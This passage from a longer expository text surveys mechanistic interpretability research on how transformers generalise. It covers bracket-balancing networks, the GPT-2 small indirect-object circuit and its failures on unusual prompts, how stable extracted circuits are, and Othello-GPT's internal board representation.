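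Another 18 networks followed a third rule, First-Symbol, on the excluded strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis, and so rejected about 55% of the strings. First-Symbol gets half of the unbalanced training strings wrong, so the networks must have used something else on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that First-Symbol is left over from an early stage of training, and that the rest of the network overrides it on ordinary strings but not on the excluded ones. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay, while every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up with Equal-Count. This fits their explanation, because weight decay tends to remove parts of a network that no longer reduce the loss. Even a correct account of how these 18 networks label their training strings would give wrong predictions for the excluded ones.

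Accuracy on ordinary strings was also a poor indicator of when a network's rule had stopped changing, because networks that came to follow Nested often did so long after this accuracy had levelled off.

### Changing the choice with strings that fit both rules

Changing the training data can change which rule networks learn, even if both rules still fit the data perfectly. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used the bracket task to test a method for choosing training data to produce a particular internal structure.

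Their method relies on the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Consider all the weight settings near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's loss by less than some small amount. Halving this amount divides the volume of these settings by about 2 to the power of λ, so a solution with a low λ leaves the weights more room to vary. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, if both solutions fit n examples equally well, then, leaving out smaller terms,

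log(odds of Nested against Equal-Count) = (λ of Equal-Count − λ of Nested) × log n.

With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 in λ would favour the solution with the lower value by about 450 to 1. The idea that ordinary training behaves like such a learner is still a hypothesis.

Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for networks close to either rule. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are balanced except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. "Almost equal" strings have two extra parentheses of one kind and spend more of their length below depth zero than above it, as in `))(())`. Both rules reject both kinds, so both would still classify every training string correctly if more of these strings were added.

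The researchers trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. On the original version, the networks rejected 31.0% of the excluded strings on average. With more almost nested strings, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 networks followed Equal-Count. With more almost equal strings, the average rose to 49.7%.

Wang and Murfet correctly predicted the rise but were wrong about its mechanism. They had chosen the almost equal strings to raise λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell in all the networks they measured, and fell most in those closest to Nested. They suggest that the theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not extend to changes as large as theirs.

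### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a network follows without running it on any excluded string. Each network outputs its answer at a special token at the end of the string, so the researchers measured every head's attention from that token to each parenthesis. They call a position a violation if the depth there is negative. In `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so only the third position is a violation.

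A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to the violations from its attention to all the other positions. If a head did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position, the researchers counted it as a hierarchical head. They found two main types:

- A violation-detecting head consistently attends more to the violations.
- A sign-matching head attends more to the violations if the string ends at a negative depth, and more to the other positions if it doesn't.

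On ordinary strings, 81% of the networks with hierarchical heads had only sign-matching ones, 9% had only violation-detecting ones, and 8% had both.

No first layer contained a hierarchical head, because a head can attend according to depth only if an earlier layer has computed something about depth. One-layer networks therefore had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned Nested.

For the 180 networks with two or three layers, the researchers predicted Nested whenever a network had a hierarchical head on ordinary strings. They counted the prediction as right if the network rejected more than half of the excluded strings. The prediction was right for 96% of the networks with such a head, but the method missed 32% of the networks that leaned towards Nested because they had no such head.

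Li and colleagues also compared several ways of ranking networks by how likely they are to follow Nested. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | Networks held out at random | Layers and weight decay not seen in fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
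| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks are already available, the training settings alone predict the rule better than attention does. Attention becomes useful for a new combination of settings. But general statistics that don't refer to depth, such as the largest attention weight, predict the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads do. Attention on ordinary strings therefore contains information about behaviour on the excluded strings, but the predictions may not depend on describing certain heads as tracking depth.

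### Why a pattern can predict a rule without carrying it out

To test whether hierarchical heads help a network follow Nested, Li and colleagues replaced the attention of every head with equal attention to all earlier tokens. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected a smaller share of excluded strings, as expected if these heads help to find violations. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected a larger share. Replacing one head's attention at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

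For this comparison, the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on the excluded strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on the excluded ones. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings instead, ablation tended to lower the share of rejected strings for both types. Ordinary strings alone would not have revealed which heads interfere with Nested.

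The attention pattern of a sign-matching head can be good evidence that a network can follow Nested, even if the head makes the network slightly worse at doing so. Suppose the early layers compute where the depth is negative, and both the head and another later component use this information. On `))((`, the component adds 3 to the score for rejecting the string and the head subtracts 1. The network rejects the string with a score of 2, which would be 3 without the head. The head is still evidence for Nested because a network that never computed depth would have neither the head nor the component.

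These numbers are invented, and Li and colleagues don't know why sign-matching heads interfere. They suggest that the heads may be a by-product of learning Nested or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The interference could follow from the definition of sign-matching. Every excluded string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions that are not violations and may pass on little evidence that the string is unbalanced. This did no harm in training, because every training string that ended at depth zero was balanced.

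The researchers found a milder version of the same effect in 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", which moves the main verb's "does" to the front. Moving the first auxiliary instead gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". In the training sentences, the first auxiliary always belonged to the main verb, so both rules gave the same result. Networks with a head that attended strongly to the main verb's auxiliary were more likely to follow the correct rule on new kinds of sentence. But ablating these heads changed the networks' average accuracy on those sentences by less than one percentage point.

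Ablation on ordinary data can also miss a component that matters on other inputs. In the bracket networks, replacing all the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on the excluded strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, finding that ablating a head changes nothing on training data doesn't show that the network never relies on it.

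### Inside a checker that tests both count and depth

Li and colleagues mostly describe single heads. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022, includes an attempt to describe a whole bracket checker. The checker was a transformer with three layers of two heads each, trained on strings of up to 40 parentheses. Its training data included strings on which Equal-Count and Nested disagree, so counting alone would not have been enough.

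The heads in this network could attend in both directions, and the network gave its answer at the start of the string. The hypothesised algorithm therefore works from right to left. At each position, a first-layer head computes p, the proportion of opening parentheses from that position to the end of the string. MLPs then use p for two tests. A string passes the count test if p is ½ for the whole string, and passes the depth test if p is at most ½ at every position. For `))((`, the values of p from the last position to the first are 1, 1, ⅔ and ½, so the string passes the count test but fails the depth test. Two later heads move the count test's result to the start of the string, and a third moves the depth test's result there. The network should accept only strings that pass both tests.

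The researchers tested versions of this account with causal scrubbing, the replacement test they also used on induction heads.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads carry the count test and one carries the depth test | 88% |
| The two count heads also check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis | 93% |
| The same, with the count heads' information traced back to the first-layer head | 88% |
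| The 93% version, with the depth test broken down by position | 77% |
| The same, with a correction for the first-layer head's attention to earlier positions | 84% |
| The detailed accounts of both tests combined | 72% |

The count heads also treated strings that begin with a closing parenthesis, such as `)(()`, as unbalanced, even when the counts were equal. This check resembles the First-Symbol rule in Li and colleagues' networks, but here it is a valid shortcut within a larger algorithm, since no balanced string begins with a closing parenthesis. The plain count test's score of 88% gave little sign that anything was missing, because a slightly wrong description often agrees with the right one on random strings.

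The first-layer head was also less exact than the description. It attended mostly to the current and later positions, but it paid some attention to earlier ones too. If a share b of its attention goes to the earlier part of the string, the head computes roughly

b × (proportion open before) + (1 − b) × (proportion open from here on)

instead of p. Take the string `)))))))(`, and suppose that b is 0.6 at the last position. The true value of p there is 1, so the string fails the depth test, but the head computes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, and the failure disappears. The count heads still reject the string, because it has seven closing parentheses and only one opening one.

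This error never changes the corrected algorithm's output. If a string has equal counts and more than half of its later part is open, then less than half of its earlier part must be. The head always gives the later part more weight than its share of the string's length, so on strings with equal counts its result is above ½ exactly when p is. The corrected depth test can therefore be wrong only on strings with unequal counts, which the count test rejects anyway.

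The percentage of loss recovered is especially hard to interpret here. The combined account recovered 72%, which corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Only about 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability that the string was balanced would have a loss of 0.57. The combined account looks good by comparison with a very bad baseline, because shuffling the outputs of such a confident network among the strings gives a loss of 4.30. The combined account does better on accuracy, with 82% against about 74% for always answering "unbalanced". In a later comment under the series' main post, *Causal scrubbing*, one of the researchers regretted having thought that they knew how to interpret these numbers.

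The score could even rise for a bad reason. In one experiment, the researchers split the input to the depth head into several parts and took each from a different string. This more specific hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. The researchers don't consider the improvement legitimate, because mixing the parts had apparently weakened signals that the original hypothesis failed to explain.

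All of these tests used random strings, on which the network was 99.99% accurate. The training data also contained strings that other models had misclassified, and the network did poorly on these. The account was not tested on them, so it may not explain the network's mistakes.

### Twenty types of bracket and unfamiliar depths

A checker only has to accept or reject a string. With several types of bracket, a language model also has to predict which type closes next. For example, after `([]{}`, the next closing bracket must be `)`. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on this task, using 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10.

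They compared the trained models with an algorithm that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand for the same architecture. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all tokens so far and averages +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one. The result is the depth divided by the number of tokens, which an MLP converts into a vector for each depth. In the second layer, a head attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In `([]{}`, the depths after each token are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the head attends to `(`, the only opening bracket at depth 1.

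The trained models roughly followed the written algorithm. The second head usually attended to the correct opening bracket, and its keys and queries varied with depth. But the first head gave extra attention to the start of the string, and its values contained information about position and bracket type that the algorithm doesn't need.

To study the second head, the researchers simplified its keys and queries in two ways, both based on 1,000 training strings. First, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, and kept only a few of the 32 dimensions. Second, they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. They also used a third simplification, one-hot attention, which needed no data and gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

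The test strings differed from the training data in several ways. A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types, so `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. The researchers measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets, and compared the simplified models' predictions with the original model's.

| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Keys and queries simplified with SVD or clustering | One-hot attention |
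|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training, with new bracket types | perfect | closest agreement, almost 100% with four SVD dimensions | close agreement |
| New structures, up to 32 tokens | almost perfect | clearly worse agreement | close agreement |
| New structures, over 32 tokens | almost perfect | clearly worse agreement | close agreement |
| Greater depths, from strings up to 20 deep | about 75% | worse agreement, with failures at depths 11 and 12 for eight SVD dimensions | slightly more accurate than the original |

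The models simplified with SVD and clustering generalised less well than the original. At depths 11 and 12, for instance, the original was often right where the version with eight dimensions failed. Anyone who used the simplified version to predict the original's behaviour would have expected too many mistakes.

When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings the same way as the training data, almost all had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for the long strings in the table. Leaving the training distribution therefore does not fully explain the gap on long strings. A simplification can look almost perfect on an easy test set and do worse on ordinary new samples. Strings with familiar structures have at most 30 tokens, because long structures rarely occur twice, so the shorter new structures are a fairer comparison. The gap appeared there too.

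The errors suggest that the simplified heads kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some finer ones. A strong direction in the keys and queries marked whether the depth was odd or even. This rules out many wrong brackets, but it can't distinguish depth 4 from depth 6. On the shorter new structures, the simplified heads often attended to a position an even number of places away from the right one, usually too early in the string.

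SVD may be another cause at greater depths, because it keeps the directions that vary most in the training strings, and none of those strings went deeper than 10. If the network uses other directions to distinguish depths 11 to 20, SVD may discard them. Fitting the simplification to deeper strings might help, but SVD could still discard a direction that varies little but matters for the output. Friedman and colleagues also had no precise prediction of how the network would represent the new depths, because they had not worked out the lower layers in detail.

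One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating the network's accuracy at greater depths. In some of the cases where the original model failed, its second head gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to others. Putting all the attention on the top position corrects this mistake, which makes the simplified model closer to the written algorithm than to the network it is supposed to describe. The same simplification had been faithful on new structures, so being faithful on one kind of unfamiliar string did not guarantee being faithful on another.

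Friedman and colleagues also looked at which predictions caused the gaps in models trained on Java code. When they simplified heads with SVD, the gap between Java and other programming languages was larger for closing brackets and repeated words than for spaces and keywords. They suggest that the first two require the network to pick out one particular earlier token, while nearby text is often enough for the others. The largest gap came from a head that behaved like an induction head. When they reduced this head's keys and queries to 16 dimensions, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on other languages, counting only words that the original model predicted correctly. Greater bracket depth in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

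## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 on prompts its algorithm does not cover

Unlike the bracket networks, which were small models with a single task, GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary text. One of its best-studied circuits completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the natural next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the bag.

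Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and compared GPT-2's logits for the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Its average probability was 49%, because words such as "the" and "her" are also possible. This probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the task.

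### Find the repeated name, suppress it, copy the other

Wang and colleagues describe the model's method as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

They attribute these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups.

| Group | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
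|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | second "John" | first "John" | record that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
| Previous Token Heads | the word after the first "John" | first "John" | mark this word as following "John" |
| Induction Heads | second "John" | the word after the first "John" | record the same repeat by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | last word | second "John" | reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John" |
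| Name Mover Heads | last word | mostly "Mary" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | last word | mostly "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | last word | varies | copy the name if the Name Mover Heads are ablated |

The S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) change the queries of the Name Mover Heads, using both the repeated name and the position of its first copy. The position has the larger effect. The induction heads therefore play an unusual role, helping to locate an earlier name instead of predicting the word that followed it.

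To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads and left the MLPs intact. They replaced each ablated activation with its average over prompts that used the same template but three different names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Paul gave a bag to". These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but contain no information about a repeated name. The circuit's average margin between the two names was 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

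Harder tests on the same kind of prompt gave worse results. When the researchers ablated the Name Mover Heads, the margin fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They then looked for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Removing random sets or whole groups showed little difference, but a step-by-step search found sets whose removal made the two margins differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The researchers could not explain most of these sets.

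### When both names occur twice

The algorithm gives no answer if both names occur more than once. A person would complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary was happy. John gave a bag to" with "Mary", but step 2 removes both names, so step 3 has nothing left to output.

Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full model. The average margin fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the subject 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the margin was 3.64 and the model preferred the subject only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself explain the drop. The algorithm helped the researchers find a weakness, but the model still chose the right name in about three quarters of cases.

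In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the extracted circuit on prompts of this kind. The indirect object is named once in 200 of their prompts, twice in another 200 and three times in another 200, and the subject always occurs twice. They took the algorithm to suppress the most frequent name, so when the indirect object "Mary" occurs three times and the subject "John" twice, they expected it to output "John".

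They report logit margins, which can be converted into a preference between the two names. If the margin is d, the indirect object's share of the two names' combined probability is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The percentages in brackets below are calculated by applying this formula to the average margins. They are not counts of correct answers, and neither is the figure of about 89% that Nainani and colleagues give for the full model with two Marys.

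| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit's margin as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 (97%) | 3.12 (96%) | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 (89%) | 2.72 (94%) | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 (77%) | 3.17 (96%) | 259% |

According to the algorithm, the model should have failed on the last two rows, but it still favoured the right name. The circuit favoured that name even more strongly, with accuracy that Nainani and colleagues describe as near-perfect. This stronger preference made the circuit less faithful to the model, most of all with three Marys.

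### How the ablation gave the circuit the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation, which in effect determines which name the circuit suppresses. In ordinary prompts, only the subject, "John", occurs twice. The original search therefore found that the heads that detect repeats matter at the second "John", and the extracted circuit keeps only their connections from that position. If a prompt also repeats "Mary", the ablation replaces the information from the second "Mary" with an average. The circuit then detects only the repeated "John", suppresses it and copies "Mary".

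The researchers call this S2 Hacking, after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject. They found it most clearly in one S-Inhibition head, which attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. Two induction heads and one Duplicate Token Head show similar differences.

Other S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to "John" in the full model too, which may be why the model still tends to choose "Mary". The word "remove" in the algorithm is also too strong, because these heads only lower the Name Mover Heads' attention to a name.

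As an invented example, suppose that a Name Mover Head gives John and Mary the same score before suppression, and treat each name as a single position. If the S-Inhibition heads subtract 3 from John's score, Mary gets e³/(e³ + 1), or 0.95, of the attention that goes to the two names. If they subtract 3 from both scores, each name gets half. If they subtract 3 from John's score and 2 from Mary's, Mary gets e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Suppressing both names can therefore weaken the right answer without eliminating it.

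To find out what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues restored connections from other words to the heads that detect repeats. This made the circuit a more accurate description of the model, though it did worse at the task. With two Marys, restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's margin to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. With three, restoring twenty connections from the second and third "Mary" gave a margin of 0.97, or 79% of the model's.

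A fresh search for important heads found the same Name Mover and S-Inhibition heads as before. The larger circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This holds for the heads and most of their functions, although the circuits overlap partly because the larger ones were built by adding to the original. Even with the added connections, the larger circuits reproduce less of the model's margin on these prompts than the original circuit does on ordinary prompts, so they are probably still incomplete.

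The order of the names also affects performance, although none of the three steps depends on it. When John later gives the bag, the full model and the enlarged circuit both do better on "Mary and John went to the shop" than on "John and Mary went to the shop". One Previous Token Head attends mostly to whichever name comes first, and the researchers suggest that it helps determine which name to suppress. Their evidence comes mainly from attention patterns, and they left a closer study of this mechanism to later work.

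### Kisses, necklaces and basketballs

The circuit can also fail on prompts that the algorithm handles correctly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the ordinary prompts on which circuits differ most from their models. They drew 1,000 prompts from the usual templates and 1,000 replacement prompts with three different names. They then ran the circuit on all one million pairs, with activations outside the circuit taken from the replacement prompt, and ranked the results.

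They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives a token the probability p and the circuit gives it q, the divergence is

the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q).

The divergence is zero if the model and the circuit assign identical probabilities. If the model assigns one name a probability of 1, the divergence is −log q, where q is the circuit's probability for that name. A value of 7 then means that the circuit assigns the name a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The divergence is a stricter test than the margin between two names because it covers every possible next token.

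In the main experiment, the replacement prompt could mention any place and object. In a second experiment, it had the same place and object as the original prompt, as in earlier work on this circuit. The researchers also tested a circuit that completes year ranges, as in the siege example, and one that fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Any replacement prompt: mean | Any replacement prompt: worst | Matched replacement prompt: mean | Matched replacement prompt: worst |
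|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Year comparison | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

In the worst pair for the indirect-object circuit, Tiffany and Sean went to the house, and the next word should have been the name of the person Sean gave a basketball to. The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Among the ten worst pairs, four mentioned a kiss, four a basketball and two a necklace. The model's top prediction was the right name in all ten, while the circuit's was "them" in eight.

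In the replacement prompt, two people go somewhere and a third gives something away, so "them" would be a sensible continuation. Components outside the circuit therefore seem to influence whether the model predicts a single name next, whereas the three-step algorithm assumes that it does. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend their choice of replacement prompts by arguing that the algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. This is a fair defence for testing how the model chooses between the two names, but their measure also includes words such as "them" and "her", which the algorithm doesn't cover.

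The exact values in the main experiment also warrant some caution. In two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top prediction was the same name as the model's. This is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13, which should mean that the circuit gives the model's preferred name almost no probability.

The matched experiment gives clearer evidence. The average divergence was much lower, so the mismatched places and objects had caused most of the earlier divergence. Only 1% of pairs had a divergence above 2.49, but in the worst cases the circuit and the model still disagreed seriously. In one, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house and Jacob gave someone a necklace. The model predicted "Stephen", while the circuit strongly favoured "Jacob". In all ten listed worst cases, the circuit predicted the subject while the model predicted the indirect object.

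uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. When they grouped the results by object, kisses and necklaces did especially badly at the extremes. But basketballs also appeared among the worst cases, and the prompts used only eight objects, so "romantic" may be the wrong category. The researchers had no explanation of the mechanism.

Their sampling method can put an upper bound on how common large divergences are, but not on how large the worst one is. With 1,049 independent pairs, for example, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at or above the true 99th percentile. The remaining 1% of pairs could still diverge much more. The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same templates.

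### A wrong rule and an incomplete subnetwork

The written algorithm and the extracted circuit can each be wrong about the network without the other being wrong in the same way.

| Prompt | Written algorithm | GPT-2 small | Extracted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary both occur twice, and John gives the bag | no name left | favours "Mary", less strongly than usual | favours "Mary" more strongly than the model |
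| Jacob occurs twice and gives the necklace, Stephen occurs once | "Stephen" | "Stephen" | "Jacob" |

The rule correctly predicts the model's answer on the necklace prompt, so the rule doesn't need rewriting. The circuit may lack components or connections that the model uses, or the ablation may have disturbed the ones it has. When both names occur twice, the rule needs to change to include some suppression of each repeated name, usually stronger for the subject.

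Running the circuit is a poor way to check the algorithm. The circuit succeeds on prompts with two Marys because the ablation removed the second repetition, which left it with an easier problem than the full model's. Its success does not show that its heads follow a better rule than the published one. Researchers have to test the algorithm and the circuit separately, comparing the output each gives with the full model's output on the same prompts.

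### When different circuits do the same thing

Researchers could find a new circuit for each kind of prompt and compare the results. The enlarged circuit for two Marys shares 92% of its connections with the original, but this overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits vary when the mechanism stays the same.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this variation on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, so the model should predict the target next. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control set that followed the natural frequencies. They found circuits with an automated method that removes a connection if replacing its activation barely changes the output. They ran it on five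 Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three samples per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also did not disrupt the task. Repeated searches within a single band gave different circuits, so much of the apparent specialisation came from the search method.

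To check that their tests could detect a difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the tests found differences in both structure and function. But on the copying task, the researchers could have missed a band-specific advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They also didn't look for specialisation at particular word positions, where Nainani and colleagues found their extra connections.

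When the researchers tested a circuit, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A list of heads is therefore an incomplete description of a circuit. In the indirect-object circuit, the same 26 heads gave a margin of 2.72 or 1.62 on the same kind of prompt, depending on ten connections.

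*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues, who found that different prompt templates for the indirect-object task gave systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small. They didn't test whether each circuit also worked on the other templates, so it is unclear how many of these differences reflect different computations.

### Keeping only the connections that survive changes to the data

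Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tried to remove this kind of variation. They take a set of prompts, delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability, and search for a circuit in what is left. After 1,000 repetitions, they keep the connections that were selected in more than a chosen share of the runs. If this share is τ and the deletion probability is p, the selection is guaranteed to stay the same after up to

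r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes to the prompt set, rounded down. A change can add, delete or replace one prompt. For ordinary indirect-object prompts, they used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, which gives log 0.6 / log 0.95, or 9.96, so the guarantee covers nine changes. It holds with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee covers which connections the method selects, but not whether the circuit will match the model on new inputs. It also depends on discarding most of the data in each run. With 100 prompts and p = 0.95, a run uses five prompts on average. A harder version of the task used p = 0.99 for a guarantee of 42 changes, which leaves an average of one prompt per run.

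Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on 100 new prompts of the original kind and 100 with distracting material. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the top prediction. The table gives each method's best score over a range of circuit sizes, with that circuit's share of the model's connections in brackets.

| Test prompts | Full model | Ordinary search | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
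| Standard task | 100% | 100% (30.0%) | 100% (12.9%) |
| Standard task with distractions | 98% | 99% (80.0%) | 100% (48.7%) |
| Harder task | 100% | 100% (20.0%) | 100% (12.5%) |
| Harder task with distractions | 79% | 85% (30.0%) | 91% (29.7%) |

The certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate. However, the circuit that did best with distractions needed almost half of the model's connections, more than the small circuit that did best on the standard prompts. Choosing the best size separately for each test also somewhat inflates the scores.

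The last row resembles the result for repeated names. The certified circuit answered 91% of the prompts correctly and the full model only 79%, so they disagreed on at least 12 of the 100 prompts. Anani and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as an improvement, which it is if the aim is to solve the task. If the aim is to describe GPT-2 small, the uncertified circuit's accuracy was closer to the model's. Their example prompts for the distracting versions mention both people more than once, so the three-step algorithm would have no name left. They didn't test whether their ablation supplied the answer in the way that Nainani and colleagues describe.

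Other researchers have used changes in circuits to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar data. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, where OOD stands for out-of-distribution, studied image classifiers. They find a circuit for each class of object in different visual styles and compute

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes.

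Suppose the circuits for dogs have a similarity of 0.9 across two styles, those for horses have 0.7, and the two dog–horse comparisons give 0.3 and 0.1. The score is the same-class average minus the different-class average, 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The researchers trained 48 classifiers with four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. On a collection of images with seven classes in four styles, the ranking by score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. The best of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58.

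This is good evidence that the score is useful for ranking such classifiers, but it isn't clear how far the result applies to language models. The argument for the ranking assumes that more accurate models always have higher scores, which Banerjee and colleagues checked only on image data. In the Pythia experiments, circuits for common and rare words differed despite having the same function, so a low score could partly reflect noise in the search. A high score also wouldn't show that a written algorithm is correct. GPT-2 small uses the same 26 heads when both names are repeated, but the three-step algorithm fails on those prompts.

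## Othello-GPT's internal board edited into unreachable positions

Researchers could test the three-step account of GPT-2 small by writing new prompts. They have to edit Othello-GPT's activations to test it on an unreachable board, because its only input is a list of moves.

### The game, the network and the two-step account

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A player may place a disc on an empty square if this traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

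In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares outside the centre, and the training data contained no boards, colours or rules. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained without any game that opened on C5 (one of the four possible first moves), predicted an illegal move 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen, so memorised games don't explain the result.

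*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the conclusion of several studies that the network first updates a representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. Editing this representation bypasses the first step, so it tests only the claim that the network uses the representation to predict legal moves.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

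Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% in the network's best layer. These probes were wrong on about 26% when trained on a network with random weights, so the probes' own computation could not explain the low error. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form.

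Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler form of the internal board by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe for these labels was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a linear probe for black and white on the same network.

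A little algebra shows how the labels can make such a difference. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × p.

If the residual stream stores m and p along two separate directions, a linear probe can read m, but no weighted sum of m and p has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so the nonlinear probe was probably using m and p to compute whether a disc was black or white.

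The new terms also match the rules of the game. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent, so a network that uses these terms needs only one rule for both players. The main benefit for the experimenters was that each state of each square now had a direction in the residual stream, which they could add to change the network's internal board.

### Changing one square

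Li and colleagues edited the board with their nonlinear probe. They let the network process a partial game, took the activation x at the last move, and chose a new board that differed from the real one in one square. They then changed x in small steps of

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss for the new board),

where α sets the size of the step. The probe's weights stay fixed, and the activation moves until the probe reports the new board.

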